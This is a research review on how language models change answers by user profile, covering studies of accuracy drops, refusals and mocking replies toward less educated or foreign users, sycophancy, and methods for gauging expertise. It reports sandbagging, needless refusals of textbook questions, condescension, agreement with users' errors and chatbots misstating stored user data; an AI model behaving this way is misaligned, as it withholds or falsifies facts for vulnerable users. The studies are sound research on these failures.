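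Such a study would need about 390 students per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in test scores, and about 1,570 to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.1. Comparing low-income and high-income students would require even more. An extra word or two per sentence would probably have a far smaller effect than the 0.4 to 0.5 found in studies of the expertise reversal effect. Researchers could improve their chances of detecting a difference by starting with explanations that differ in content, such as ones that omit a step or define a term for only one group.

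## Less accurate answers for users who seem less educated

Whether a simpler explanation harms a student depends on what the student already knows, but a false one can harm anyone. People with little education may be the least able to notice the mistake. *Who's Asking?* sets out the principle that a model may adapt its wording and complexity to the user but should give everyone the same facts.

In terms of the probabilities from the first section, let *C* be the set of correct answers to a question *x*. The total probability of a correct answer,

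Σ P(*y* | *x*, *u*), summed over every *y* in *C*,

should be the same for every profile *u*. A profile can make one correct answer likelier than another, such as an example about a drug trial instead of a formula. It should not make wrong answers likelier. A profile that improves accuracy also breaks the rule, because it shows that the model could have given everyone else a better answer.

### When a profession may change the answer

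Suppose a nurse and a farmer each ask a model for the most paracetamol an adult can take in a day. The usual maximum is 4 grams. The model might also tell the nurse that very light patients may need less, and the farmer that many cold remedies contain paracetamol too. Both answers are true and give the same limit. If the model left out the figure and just advised the farmer to be careful, its answer would still be true, but the model would be withholding what he asked for.

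Some questions have different true answers for different people. The answer to "Am I allowed to give flu jabs?" may be yes for a nurse and no for a farmer, because "I" refers to the person asking. We can test for this by rewriting the question without "I". "Is a registered nurse allowed to give flu jabs?" has the same answer in a given country whoever asks, so the user's profile should not affect the answer.

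A user's profession may also affect whether a model should answer at all. It could reasonably matter if they want instructions for opening a particular safe, though the model can't verify it, but it is irrelevant to a trivia question. In *Who's Asking?*, a model correctly answered "Greece" when asked which European country's parliament is called the Vouli, but refused to help with illegal activities when the user asking was described as a skilled safecracker.

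### Sandbagging

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) gave the name "sandbagging" to a model's tendency to give worse answers to users who seem unable to judge them. The researchers placed biographies of "very educated" and "very uneducated" users before questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Accuracy was lower for the uneducated users. A lower score alone can't show that the model is withholding correct answers, although the name suggests it.

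The experiment used only one set of questions, and the models it tested were not available to the public. The results include no scores for questions asked without a biography, so they can't show whether the uneducated profile lowered accuracy or the educated one raised it.

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tested the idea on six newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They replaced TruthfulQA with 750 reasoning problems that they checked by hand, because many published test questions contain errors. Both kinds of biography lowered accuracy by about 1% on average, and the models did 0.1% better for uneducated users than for educated ones. This is good evidence against a large effect on reasoning problems in general, but weaker evidence about misconceptions. With 750 problems per model, a gap of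 two or three points in a single model would also be hard to distinguish from chance.

### Biographies before science questions

The most detailed evidence comes from Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They put a short first-person biography before each multiple-choice question. To isolate the effect of education, they wrote one pair of biographies for an American and one for an Iranian, with very similar wording and the same hobbies within each pair. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

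| Model and test | No biography | American, highly educated | American, less educated | Iranian, highly educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
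| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

On SciQ, Claude failed to answer 4.4% of questions correctly when given no biography, 8.3% when the biography described a less educated American, and 30.7% when it described a less educated Iranian. The fairest way to measure the effect of education is to compare users from the same country. The failure rate was 2.4 points higher for the less educated American than for the more educated one, a gap only about twice its standard error. Between the two Iranians, the gap was 25.5 points.

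Claude's SciQ score was no lower for highly educated Iranian users and only slightly lower for American users with little education. For Iranian users with little education, it was 24.8 points lower. Gupta and colleagues' claim that disadvantages compound was doubtful for the difficulty of explanations, but it clearly holds for Claude's accuracy on SciQ.

The size of the drop depended on the biography. In another experiment, with different descriptions of less educated Iranians, Claude scored about 80% on SciQ instead of 69.3%. For less educated Chinese users it scored 83% to 85%, and for less educated Americans about 92%. It also did slightly worse on average when the same biography had a woman's name.

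GPT-4's accuracy barely changed in the matched comparison, but in the other experiment it averaged 96.1% on SciQ for six highly educated users and 93.8% for six less educated ones. The less educated users therefore went without a correct answer about 60% more often. The users' biographies differed in more than education. The researchers adapted the highly educated ones from the web pages of real doctoral students and used GPT-4 to help write the others.

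Education alone doesn't explain Llama's results. In the matched comparison, it did worse on SciQ for the highly educated American than for the less educated one, and most of the biographies raised its score on TruthfulQA. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report no systematic difference between real and generated biographies, but Llama scored 67.4% on SciQ for a highly educated American with a generated biography and about 90% for those with real ones. Something else in the generated text, perhaps the irrelevant hobbies, may have lowered this small model's accuracy.

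### Refusals and mock dialect

Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from questions it declined to answer. Across both tests, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. The rate for less educated Americans was 3.0%, so low education alone did not have this effect. GPT-4 refused almost no questions, and Llama refused less than 2% for every group.

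The extra refusals average about 7 points, so they can't explain the whole 25-point gap between the two Iranians on SciQ unless the lower-scoring biography led to far more refusals than the others.

Claude avoided certain subjects with less educated users from Iran and Russia, including nuclear power, anatomy, women's health, drugs and the 9/11 attacks. The earlier version of the paper, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), includes some of these replies. When a Russian villager asked on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that the question was unrelated to fishing, cars and folk music, and suggested consulting a doctor. It answered the question for other users. Withholding a textbook fact from only some users breaks the principle, even though Claude said nothing false about ovulation.

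The researchers also found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. These figures seem to be shares of Claude's refusals rather than of all its answers, because the researchers say they examined responses "in the case of refusals". If so, and if the share was the same for all less educated users, about 5% of all answers to the foreign users were condescending refusals. But some of the printed examples do answer the question, so it isn't entirely clear which responses the researchers counted.

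### Why accuracy might fall

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings is partly responsible. People who know little about a subject may give high ratings to answers that match their mistaken beliefs, and a model could learn to give such answers to users who seem uninformed. This fits the finding that GPT-4 and Llama did significantly worse for less educated users only on the TruthfulQA questions designed to exploit models' weaknesses. It fits the results on science questions less well. Few people hold a firm false belief about which group of animals shares the amniotic egg, so a model trained to please them would have no particular wrong answer to give.

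Models may also learn the association from text. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, points out that questions in textbook language tend to get textbook-quality answers, while questions with typos and poor grammar may get worse ones. A model trained to continue such text could reproduce the pattern without estimating what the user can check. Poole-Dayan and colleagues add that native English speakers often judge non-native speakers to be less intelligent and competent, a prejudice that training text may contain. This could explain why Claude did worst for foreign users with little schooling. But GPT-4 presumably learned from similar text and its accuracy changed very little, so later training must also matter.

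Claude may also have treated the biography as a character to play. One of the less educated users was Jimmy from Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'", repairs old cars and whittles wood. In reply to the question about amniotic eggs, Claude wrote that it knew more about car repair and whittling than biology. In reply to another question, about investing, it wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." Claude was speaking as the user in these replies, and a wrong answer would fit a character who doesn't know the right one.

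The prompt format made it easy for the model to mistake the user's biography for its own. The biography began "Hello, my name is", and the question followed directly, with no explanation of whose biography it was or why it was there. A model that receives a profile in a labelled system message should be much less likely to confuse the user with itself. If role-playing caused most of the drop in accuracy, the results would provide little evidence about the effects of custom instructions or memory.

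Role-playing can't explain everything, though. In many refusals, Claude clearly addressed the user and suggested talking about the user's hobbies instead. It also correctly told the Russian villager that the answer to one question was a bar graph, but mocked his speech by answering in imitation broken English. It called him by name in that answer, so it had kept its own role separate from his.

*Who's Asking?* gives a rough idea of how common each kind of failure is, based on 2,000 cases in which adding a profile unrelated to the question changed whether the answer was correct. The models claimed not to know something in 868 cases, remarked that the question didn't match the user in 565, withheld information because of the user's supposed intentions in 229, and took on the user's identity in 35. The last figure may be low because the profiles were single phrases, which give a model less of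 an identity to adopt than Jimmy's biography does, and because a system prompt told the models to answer objectively.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving a model the same biography in two forms, once as first-person text with no label and once labelled as a description of the user. If the drop in accuracy disappeared in the second form, confusion about roles would be the main cause. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used one format throughout, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

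### Tests on later models

All three models in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study date from the first half of 2024 or earlier. No published study appears to have repeated their comparison of education levels on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The size of the effect in current models is therefore unknown.

*Who's Asking?*, the nearest later test, compared how accurately Claude 3 Sonnet and two later models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered users with different reading levels. On biomedical research questions, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 40.8% for advanced readers and 31.0% for those at the lowest level. The gap was much smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (52.2% and 51.1%), but on graduate-level science questions that model scored 53.8% and 48.5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no significant differences between reading levels.

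The profiles for the lowest reading level seem to describe children, such as "a young student who likes learning about famous doctors", so age may have affected the results as much as education. Higher-status users didn't always get more accurate answers. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 49.2% of the biomedical questions correctly for users with little authority in the field, such as school pupils preparing a science project, and 44.6% for leading experts.

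The study also included two models from 2025, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1, but tested them only with profiles that matched the question or had nothing to do with it. On the biomedical questions, an unrelated profile lowered Llama 4's accuracy from 49.4% to 45.1% and DeepSeek-R1's from 45.1% to 41.8%. On trivia questions, neither model's accuracy changed by more than a point. A matching profile raised DeepSeek-R1's biomedical score to 47.8%. A nurse might get a slightly more accurate answer to a medical question than a farmer, even if neither mentioned their education.

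The most recent evidence comes from *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its framework, PRISK, covers 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For a few of the models, such as GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers compared accuracy with and without a user profile on questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. The profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3%. Each profile combined ten attributes, including education, health and marital status, so the study can't show whether less educated users fared worse.

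The paper's larger headline figures are for problems other than inaccuracy. On average, personalisation worsened the models' scores by 45.9% for irrelevant references to the user, 41.7% for leaving out useful options, and 61.7% for excessive agreement. A correct answer can still score badly for irrelevant references. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained gross domestic product to a retired police officer, but then clumsily compared it to crime statistics because of his old job.

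Leaving out options comes closer to breaching the principle. When the researchers asked about common kinds of side income, the answers for users in poor health tended to omit consulting and other better-paid work. Such a list can mislead users about what is common even if every item on it is true.

### Real users' personalised chatbots

In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) studied real users, whose profiles are messier than invented ones. They had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same 13 questions into their own accounts and copy back the replies. They also sent the questions to the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any user information.

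Only four of the questions came from standard benchmarks, two on college medicine and two on ethics. On the medical questions, the replies users received were spread across more answer options than the replies from the bare models. For one medical question, the replies to different users covered all four options, only one of which was correct.

This shows that people can get different answers to the same factual question in everyday use, but not how often, because the researchers chose questions on which the bare models already gave varying answers. The chat apps may also add their own instructions, so some of the extra variation may be unrelated to the user. The study recruited equal numbers of Black and white men and women but did not compare users by education.

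Wang, Ho and Koyejo ran a test of 514 general-knowledge questions with ten simulated users. Gemini scored lower for every simulated user than in any of its runs without one. Scores also varied more between users than between repeated runs without a user, by amounts comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public ranking. Someone who picks a model by its ranking may therefore get accuracy that differs from the published score by more than the gap between competing models.

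### Agreement with a user's mistake

Users' stated beliefs may affect accuracy far more than their stated personal characteristics. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users too readily. They tested nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with invented user profiles that covered age, education, income, intelligence and personality.

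In one of their tests, the models answered 999 multiple-choice questions on law and philosophy. The user then claimed to strongly believe a wrong answer, with or without a user profile. The claim lowered accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points in philosophy and 15 in law. Adding a profile lowered it by only about one more point in each subject and did not significantly change how often most models agreed with the user's mistake. For Mistral Small 3.2, a profile reduced agreement on the law questions from 67.8% to 57.2%.

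This counts somewhat against the idea that models use a profile to guess which false beliefs to confirm. But the profiles were random, and the researchers did not report results by education, so the average could hide a larger effect for less educated users. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they could not give a correct but evasive answer.

Profiles had more influence where the questions had no agreed answer. When models had a profile, they were more open to the user's position in a debate, but they challenged the user's assumptions more often when giving personal advice. Their advice also contained more hedging, such as "might" and "perhaps". Such hedging would also matter in a factual explanation. For example, "A p-value might not be the probability that the drug does nothing" presents a plain error as a matter of opinion.

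A nurse who asks "So a p-value is the chance that the drug does nothing, right?" may therefore be more likely to get a wrong answer than one who mentions that she left school at 16, even though the first nurse most needs the correction.

### Keeping the profile away from the facts

A simple instruction can remove much of the effect. *Who's Asking?* tested a system prompt that described the model as an objective question-answering assistant. An unrelated profile changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on short factual questions by 22% of its original value without the prompt, but by only 0.3% with it. For the older Claude 3 Sonnet, the prompt reduced the change only from 89% to 58%, so the method depends on how well a model follows such instructions.

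Wang, Wu and colleagues had models consider whether a question required the user's profile and memories before answering it. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant references rose from 15.6 to 91.0 out of 100, but the profile still shaped its answers. They included only 38.9% of the options that would have been useful to the user, up from 30.6%, compared with 83.0% when the model had no information about the user. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes the underlying problem as personal and factual information being entangled inside the model, and reports a method that restores accuracy without making the answers less personal.

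A stricter approach would be to have the model answer the question before it receives the profile, and use the profile only to rewrite that answer. The profile could then not affect which facts the model first retrieved or whether it refused. Rewriting could still introduce mistakes, such as changing a correct definition of a p-value into the probability that the result was due to chance, so the system would also need to check the rewritten answer against the original.

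## Asking, observing and letting users correct the model

Even if a system doesn't let the user's profile change the facts it gives, it still has to decide how much to explain. The model could ask a nurse what she knows instead of relying on her job title. It could also look for clues in how she writes, or make a guess that she can easily correct.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a reader has a 70% chance of knowing a term, and that a needless explanation carries a penalty of 1 and a missing one a penalty of 4. The average penalty is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for explaining the term and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for leaving it unexplained, so a model that can't ask should explain it. If the model can ask, a true answer would avoid both errors, so asking is worthwhile if the burden on the reader carries a penalty of less than 0.7.

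A question is worth at most the smaller of *p* × *a* and (1 − *p*) × *m*, where the symbols have the same meanings as in the earlier rule for when to explain a term. The table shows this limit for *a* = 1 and *m* = 4.

| Chance that the reader knows the term | Average cost of explaining | Average cost of not explaining | Most that a question can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
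| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A question is worth most at 0.8, where the two choices are equally good. Even there it is worth less than 1, the penalty for a needless explanation, so asking about a single term is worthwhile only if answering is less trouble than reading the definition. Answering is usually at least as much trouble, because "Do you know what a null hypothesis is?" takes nearly as long to read as a short definition, and the reader then has to type a reply and wait.

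A question is more useful when one reply indicates whether the reader knows several terms. If an answer contains ten terms and the reader has a 70% chance of knowing each, explaining them all produces seven unnecessary explanations on average. A question such as "Have you studied statistics?" would avoid an average of 3.5 explanations even if it eliminated only half of the unnecessary ones.

The calculation assumes that people answer correctly, but some claim to know terms they don't. Suppose everyone who knows the term says so, and 20% of those who don't know it also claim to. The model would then leave the term undefined for some people who need it explained. The average loss would be 0.3 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.24, reducing the question's value from 0.7 to 0.46. If more than 58% of those who don't know the term claimed to know it, the question would be worth nothing, because the model should explain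 the term whatever they said.

Optional definitions also make asking less useful. If three-quarters of the people who need a definition open it, an optional definition has a loss of 0.4 in this example, so asking is better only if its loss is below 0.4.

### Questions that test knowledge

*Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) describes PASSING, a system that questions users before answering them and places them on one of five levels, from novice to expert. Its questions cover their knowledge and reasoning, and it needs only 1.2 questions on average. A system like this could ask the nurse what she would conclude from a drug trial with *p* = 0.03. If she replied that there was a 3% chance that the drug did nothing, her answer would reveal a misunderstanding that she could not have reported in a self-rating.

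Cao and Huang developed the questions through practice conversations with simulated users. After each round, a language model examined which questions had revealed the most and turned the results into general strategies. The final system had 13 strategies for what to ask and 8 for how to ask it. Some of the simulated users could refuse to answer, so the system also had to learn to phrase its questions in a way they would accept.

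The table shows how often two models identified the right level on questions from two exam datasets, MMLU-Pro and ARC-MCAS. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model and test | From the user's question alone | PASSING with simulated users | PASSING with people playing a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 16.0% | 77.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o, ARC-MCAS | 20.0% | 87.4% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, MMLU-Pro | 20.0% | 77.1% | 67.3% |
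| DeepSeek V4-Pro, ARC-MCAS | 22.0% | 78.9% | 56.0% |

PASSING increased accuracy by an average of 288%, making it nearly four times as accurate as the methods it was compared with, though Cao and Huang describe the improvement as nearly threefold. But those methods had almost no chance of doing better than guessing. The researchers assigned each user's level separately from the exam question, so the same words could come from a novice or an expert. Real users choose their own words, which usually give at least some evidence of what they know.

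The simulated users also made the task easier. GPT-4o Mini played them, using a list of concepts they were allowed to know and a description of how people at each level think. The descriptions came from the Dreyfus model, a theory of how people acquire skills. PASSING used the same theory to classify users, so simulated novices showed the behaviour it used to identify novices.

The human test doesn't fully solve this problem. Ten graduate students in computer science and artificial intelligence each played users at all five levels, following the same descriptions and a list of concepts each user was supposed to know. A graduate student pretending to be a novice can avoid technical terms, but probably won't make the mistakes of a real beginner. Nobody took part at their own level, so the results show how well PASSING recognises people acting as novices or experts.

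Removing either set of strategies lowered accuracy with simulated users by no more than 14 points, so most of the gain came from asking anything at all. The choice of question still affected satisfaction. Questions that were too hard tended to frustrate users, who tolerated easy ones better. The students rated conversations with PASSING between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5, but they were volunteers in an experiment and did not need the answers, so someone in a hurry may be less patient.

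### Clues from wording and typing

Park and colleagues tried to estimate expertise without interrupting the user. Their system, ExPerT, gives a language model the user's question and measurements of how they typed it. For each word, these include how long the user held down the keys, the gaps between keys, the number of backspaces and the typing speed. Students in the study who rated themselves as more expert typed technical terms faster and more evenly.

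Using typing data and wording together can correct mistakes a model makes when it relies on only one of them. GPT-4.1 classed the student who asked for "everything" about priority scheduling as a novice from the wording, but recognised the student as an expert when it also received the typing data. Another student typed a chemistry question fluently, and the model rated them as proficient from the keystrokes alone, but as a beginner when it also considered what they had asked.

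The next table shows the average difference between the estimates and the students' self-ratings on a five-step scale. The third row follows from the distribution of ratings. For the last three rows, the model also received ten earlier questions from the same student and the student's rating of each.

| Basis of the estimate | Average error in steps |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.600 |
| Best earlier method tested, which uses past dialogue | 1.162 |
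| Always answering "novice" | 0.95 |
| Typing and ten rated questions | 0.790 |
| Wording and ten rated questions | 0.488 |
| Wording, typing and ten rated questions | 0.398 |

ExPerT's error was 65.7% lower than the best earlier method's, but that method did worse than calling everyone a novice. Keystrokes reduced the error by only 18%, from 0.488 to 0.398. Much of the rest of the reduction probably came from the user's ten earlier ratings of their own expertise, since the system did worse when its examples came from other students. ExPerT therefore works best when it has already asked the user about their expertise ten times.

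The main results don't compare the model's estimates with a rule that repeats the student's usual rating, which would be a useful comparison. The model seems to have partly relied on such a rule, since it gave the chemistry student's earlier beginner ratings as one reason for its estimate.

The higher satisfaction in the main study is evidence that asking works, but not that observing does, because those answers used the students' own ratings. The smaller follow-up is a better test of observation. Answers based on ExPerT's estimates scored 3.98, almost as high as those based on self-ratings (4.01) and well above those that ignored expertise. Once the system had its ten examples, students could stop rating every question, with little loss of satisfaction. But because the system learned to predict self-ratings, it would also reproduce a student's overconfidence.

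Typing data poses a high privacy risk for such a small improvement. People's typing rhythms are distinctive, and Park and colleagues warn that the data could help identify someone. They suggest processing it on the user's own device. They also point out that tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment can affect typing. A nurse with a tremor could therefore get simpler explanations than her knowledge of statistics warrants.

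A longer record of what someone has written doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. *Can AI Guess What You Know?* used 27,188 workplace Slack messages that 43 people had sent over more than seven years. Language models listed the skills and concepts in the messages and estimated how well each person knew them. Twenty-seven of the people then rated their own knowledge from 0 to 100. As mentioned earlier, the models' estimates were off by an average of 21 to 33 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest average error and the three OpenAI models had the largest. If the self-ratings had been spread evenly over the scale, always guessing 50 would have been off by 25 points on average.

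The participants had sent between 3 and 10,819 messages each. Estimates were poor for people who had written very little, but beyond that, more messages did not reliably improve them. Much of what people write at work is thanks, small talk and arrangements, which reveal little about what they know. A chatbot that remembers years of conversations may have the same problem.

The study sent parts of the chat logs to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The participants had agreed to take part, but 16 of the 43 people in the chats were colleagues who were not participants. The researchers accept that many organisations could not allow this outside a study. Asking the user is also simpler for a question such as whether a nurse knows the term "null hypothesis", which she could answer in a few seconds.

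### Keeping up with what the user learns

A user can learn enough in a single conversation to make an accurate estimate of their knowledge out of date. *KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated learners to test whether assistants adjust to this. It represents each topic as a network of concepts, some of which a learner must understand before others. A simulated learner starts out unaware of a concept, struggling with it, partly understanding it or knowing it well.

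A good explanation moves the simulated learner up one step, but only as far as their understanding of earlier concepts allows. A learner who doesn't understand null hypotheses cannot master p-values, however clearly the assistant explains them. Mentioning a concept only makes the learner aware of it. Too many new concepts at once slow the learner down. The simulated learner never forgets.

To check the simulation, Lee and colleagues collected 705 conversations between people and assistants about competition mathematics or specialist questions. They had tested the people beforehand and divided them into novice, intermediate and advanced groups. They compared assistants that used different models or styles of explanation. Where the human results showed a clear enough difference, the same assistant did better in the simulation in 53 of 72 comparisons (74%), compared with the 50% expected by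 chance.

Agreement was best for novices, at 23 of 25 comparisons, but no better than chance for intermediates in mathematics. Modelling the learner's knowledge also gave only a slight advantage over the best simpler simulation. In ratings of overall quality, the simulation that modelled knowledge agreed with people in about 17 of 22 cases, and the simpler one agreed in about 16.

Lee and colleagues then tested nine assistants with the simulated learners. For novices, 65% of the concepts the assistants explained were wasted, because the learner lacked the necessary background or had too much to take in. For advanced learners, 89% were concepts they already knew. The 89% figure is less reliable, because the simulation matched advanced users less well and because any complete answer will repeat a lot to someone who already knows most of the topic.

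The best assistant depended on the learner's level. Novices learned the most from DeepSeek V4, but it also overloaded them more than almost any other model. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall with advanced learners but ranked sixth for how much novices learned. A company that chose an assistant by its average score could therefore serve beginners badly without noticing.

### What people want personalised

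People may not want a model to infer what they know, even if it does so accurately. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people in the United States. Each person saw 20 of 60 typical chatbot requests and chose which ones they wanted personalised. The most popular request was what to make for dinner, at 66%, and the least popular were two programming questions, at 21%. Requests that involved understanding something averaged 27%, the lowest of the six kinds of thinking in the study. Questions about education averaged 34%.

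The survey doesn't show that most people want the same explanation as everyone else. An earlier version of the paper, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues' *Personalization in Practice*, explains that the survey defined personalisation as automatic customisation that the user had not asked for, based on what the chatbot already knew or had inferred. Someone who writes "I'm a nurse" in a question has asked for the answer to take this into account. The margin of error also implies that only about five of the 60 requests were about understanding something. Park and colleagues' students liked answers fitted to their expertise, but they had stated that expertise with each question.

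Wang and colleagues compared these wishes with what people got in the field study of real ChatGPT and Gemini accounts. Seven of the study's questions asked for recommendations that the survey had also covered. The chatbots generally seemed to personalise more than people wanted, except for cuisines and dating apps. When asked about cuisines, ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 users.

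The researchers measured personalisation by the share of recommendations outside the five most common ones. This measure may overstate personalisation because it also counts random variation, and chatbots vary their answers even for the same user. Because the study measured recommendations, it doesn't show how explanations vary.

The field study also suggests that paired-profile tests can exaggerate differences between groups. When the researchers added "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request for films, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* every time, compared with 6% of the time for white users. Only one of the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black, received that recommendation. The tutoring audits also put blunt descriptions of students into the prompt, so the gaps they found may be larger than those in ordinary use. A real user who mentions their race could still get the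 stronger effect.

Switching off personalisation does not suit everyone. Black respondents were more worried than white respondents about both stereotyped answers (6.4 against 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 10) and generic ones (6.2 against 4.8). Wang and colleagues call this a double bind, because a generic answer may suit people unlike them, while a personalised one may rest on a stereotype.

### Correcting a stored profile

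Users can remove a wrong guess from an editable profile only if they know the profile exists. In the field study, 68% of the ChatGPT users did not know about the chatbot's list of saved memories, including 55% of those who had entries on it. After looking at their lists, 23% wanted to edit them for privacy reasons and another 36% said they might. One user said that nothing on the list was true.

Despite this, 91% then said that they would use memory in future. By the end of the study, only 26% said so. Wang and colleagues think that seeing personalised answers changed people's minds. The study had no comparison group, though, so the repeated questions about personalisation may have contributed. Small payments can also change people's choices about privacy. In the earlier version of the paper, Wang and colleagues report that users were twice as likely to share their memory lists when offered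 an extra $0.40.

Users could instead write rules for when the chatbot should personalise, but many find this hard. Of the 1,200 people surveyed, 22% wanted no personalisation for work or professional topics, while 9% wanted it only for work. Others wrote instructions too vague to follow, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required". A model also couldn't use a rule about work to decide whether to define "null hypothesis" for a nurse reading about her own illness.

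Asking a chatbot what information it has about a user is unreliable, even for a name. ChatGPT told 39% of the users who had put their name in its custom instructions that it didn't know their name. It gave a name to 24% of those who had not entered one, and 15 of these 36 names were wrong. Software could avoid this problem by directly showing users the stored text that it included with their question.

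### Stating assumptions in the answer

A model can also let users correct a guess by stating it where the answer depends on it, for example by beginning with "I'm assuming you know what a null hypothesis is." This is more useful than the model's account of the information it has about the reader, because she can check the stated assumption by seeing whether the answer defines the term. Participants who tried Chen and colleagues' dashboard wanted to see and change how the model represented them, and a stated assumption gives users some of that control without a separate display.

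When a model states what it assumes the reader knows, it should name the specific term. Readers then don't have to find the gap in their knowledge themselves, as the students in Wittwer and colleagues' experiment had to. "I'm assuming a basic knowledge of statistics" is much less useful, because a nurse who misreads p-values might sincerely agree. Even a specific assumption won't reveal a misconception, so the answer still needs to correct common misreadings.

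None of these studies tested whether stating assumptions helps people learn. A list of ten assumptions could become tiresome, and some readers would ignore them, as some ignore optional definitions. Stated assumptions are probably most useful for one or two terms that the rest of the answer depends on. A model could also give a short answer first and then offer to go into the mathematics, so that users don't have to answer a question before getting help.

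A correction is also good evidence for later answers. Wu and colleagues found that a few dozen of a reader's own ratings could greatly improve predictions based on that reader's papers. If the nurse replies that she doesn't know the term, the system could save that, but not as "new to statistics", which goes beyond what she said. It also needs to record that it has now explained the term to her, or the entry could be out of date a minute after her reply.

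### OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidance

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. In an April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to "reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. The calculation at the start of this section follows the same principle, since a question is worth asking only if the reply could change the answer.

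In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and support for human agency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should be able to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". A new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

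The new version also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, and lists paternalism as one of the risks. The warning is about what people want rather than what they know, but a model can easily confuse the two. If it leaves an equation out of its answer to a farmer because it guesses that he would prefer something simple, it has privately decided what he wants.

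Under the Model Spec's new guidance on context, as Mowshowitz summarises it, models should use a person's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. A physicist who asks for a beginner's explanation should therefore get one, despite their job title. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's comparable document for Claude, its constitution, as placing more emphasis on character and virtue.

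According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also wants its models to work personal context into an answer silently or naturally where possible. This would prevent clumsy references to a user's job, but users can't correct an assumption they don't notice. A model can avoid both problems by stating what it assumes the reader knows and leaving out the personal detail behind the guess. For example, a nurse who reads "I'm assuming you know what a null hypothesis is" can correct the assumption, even if the sentence doesn't begin with "As a nurse".
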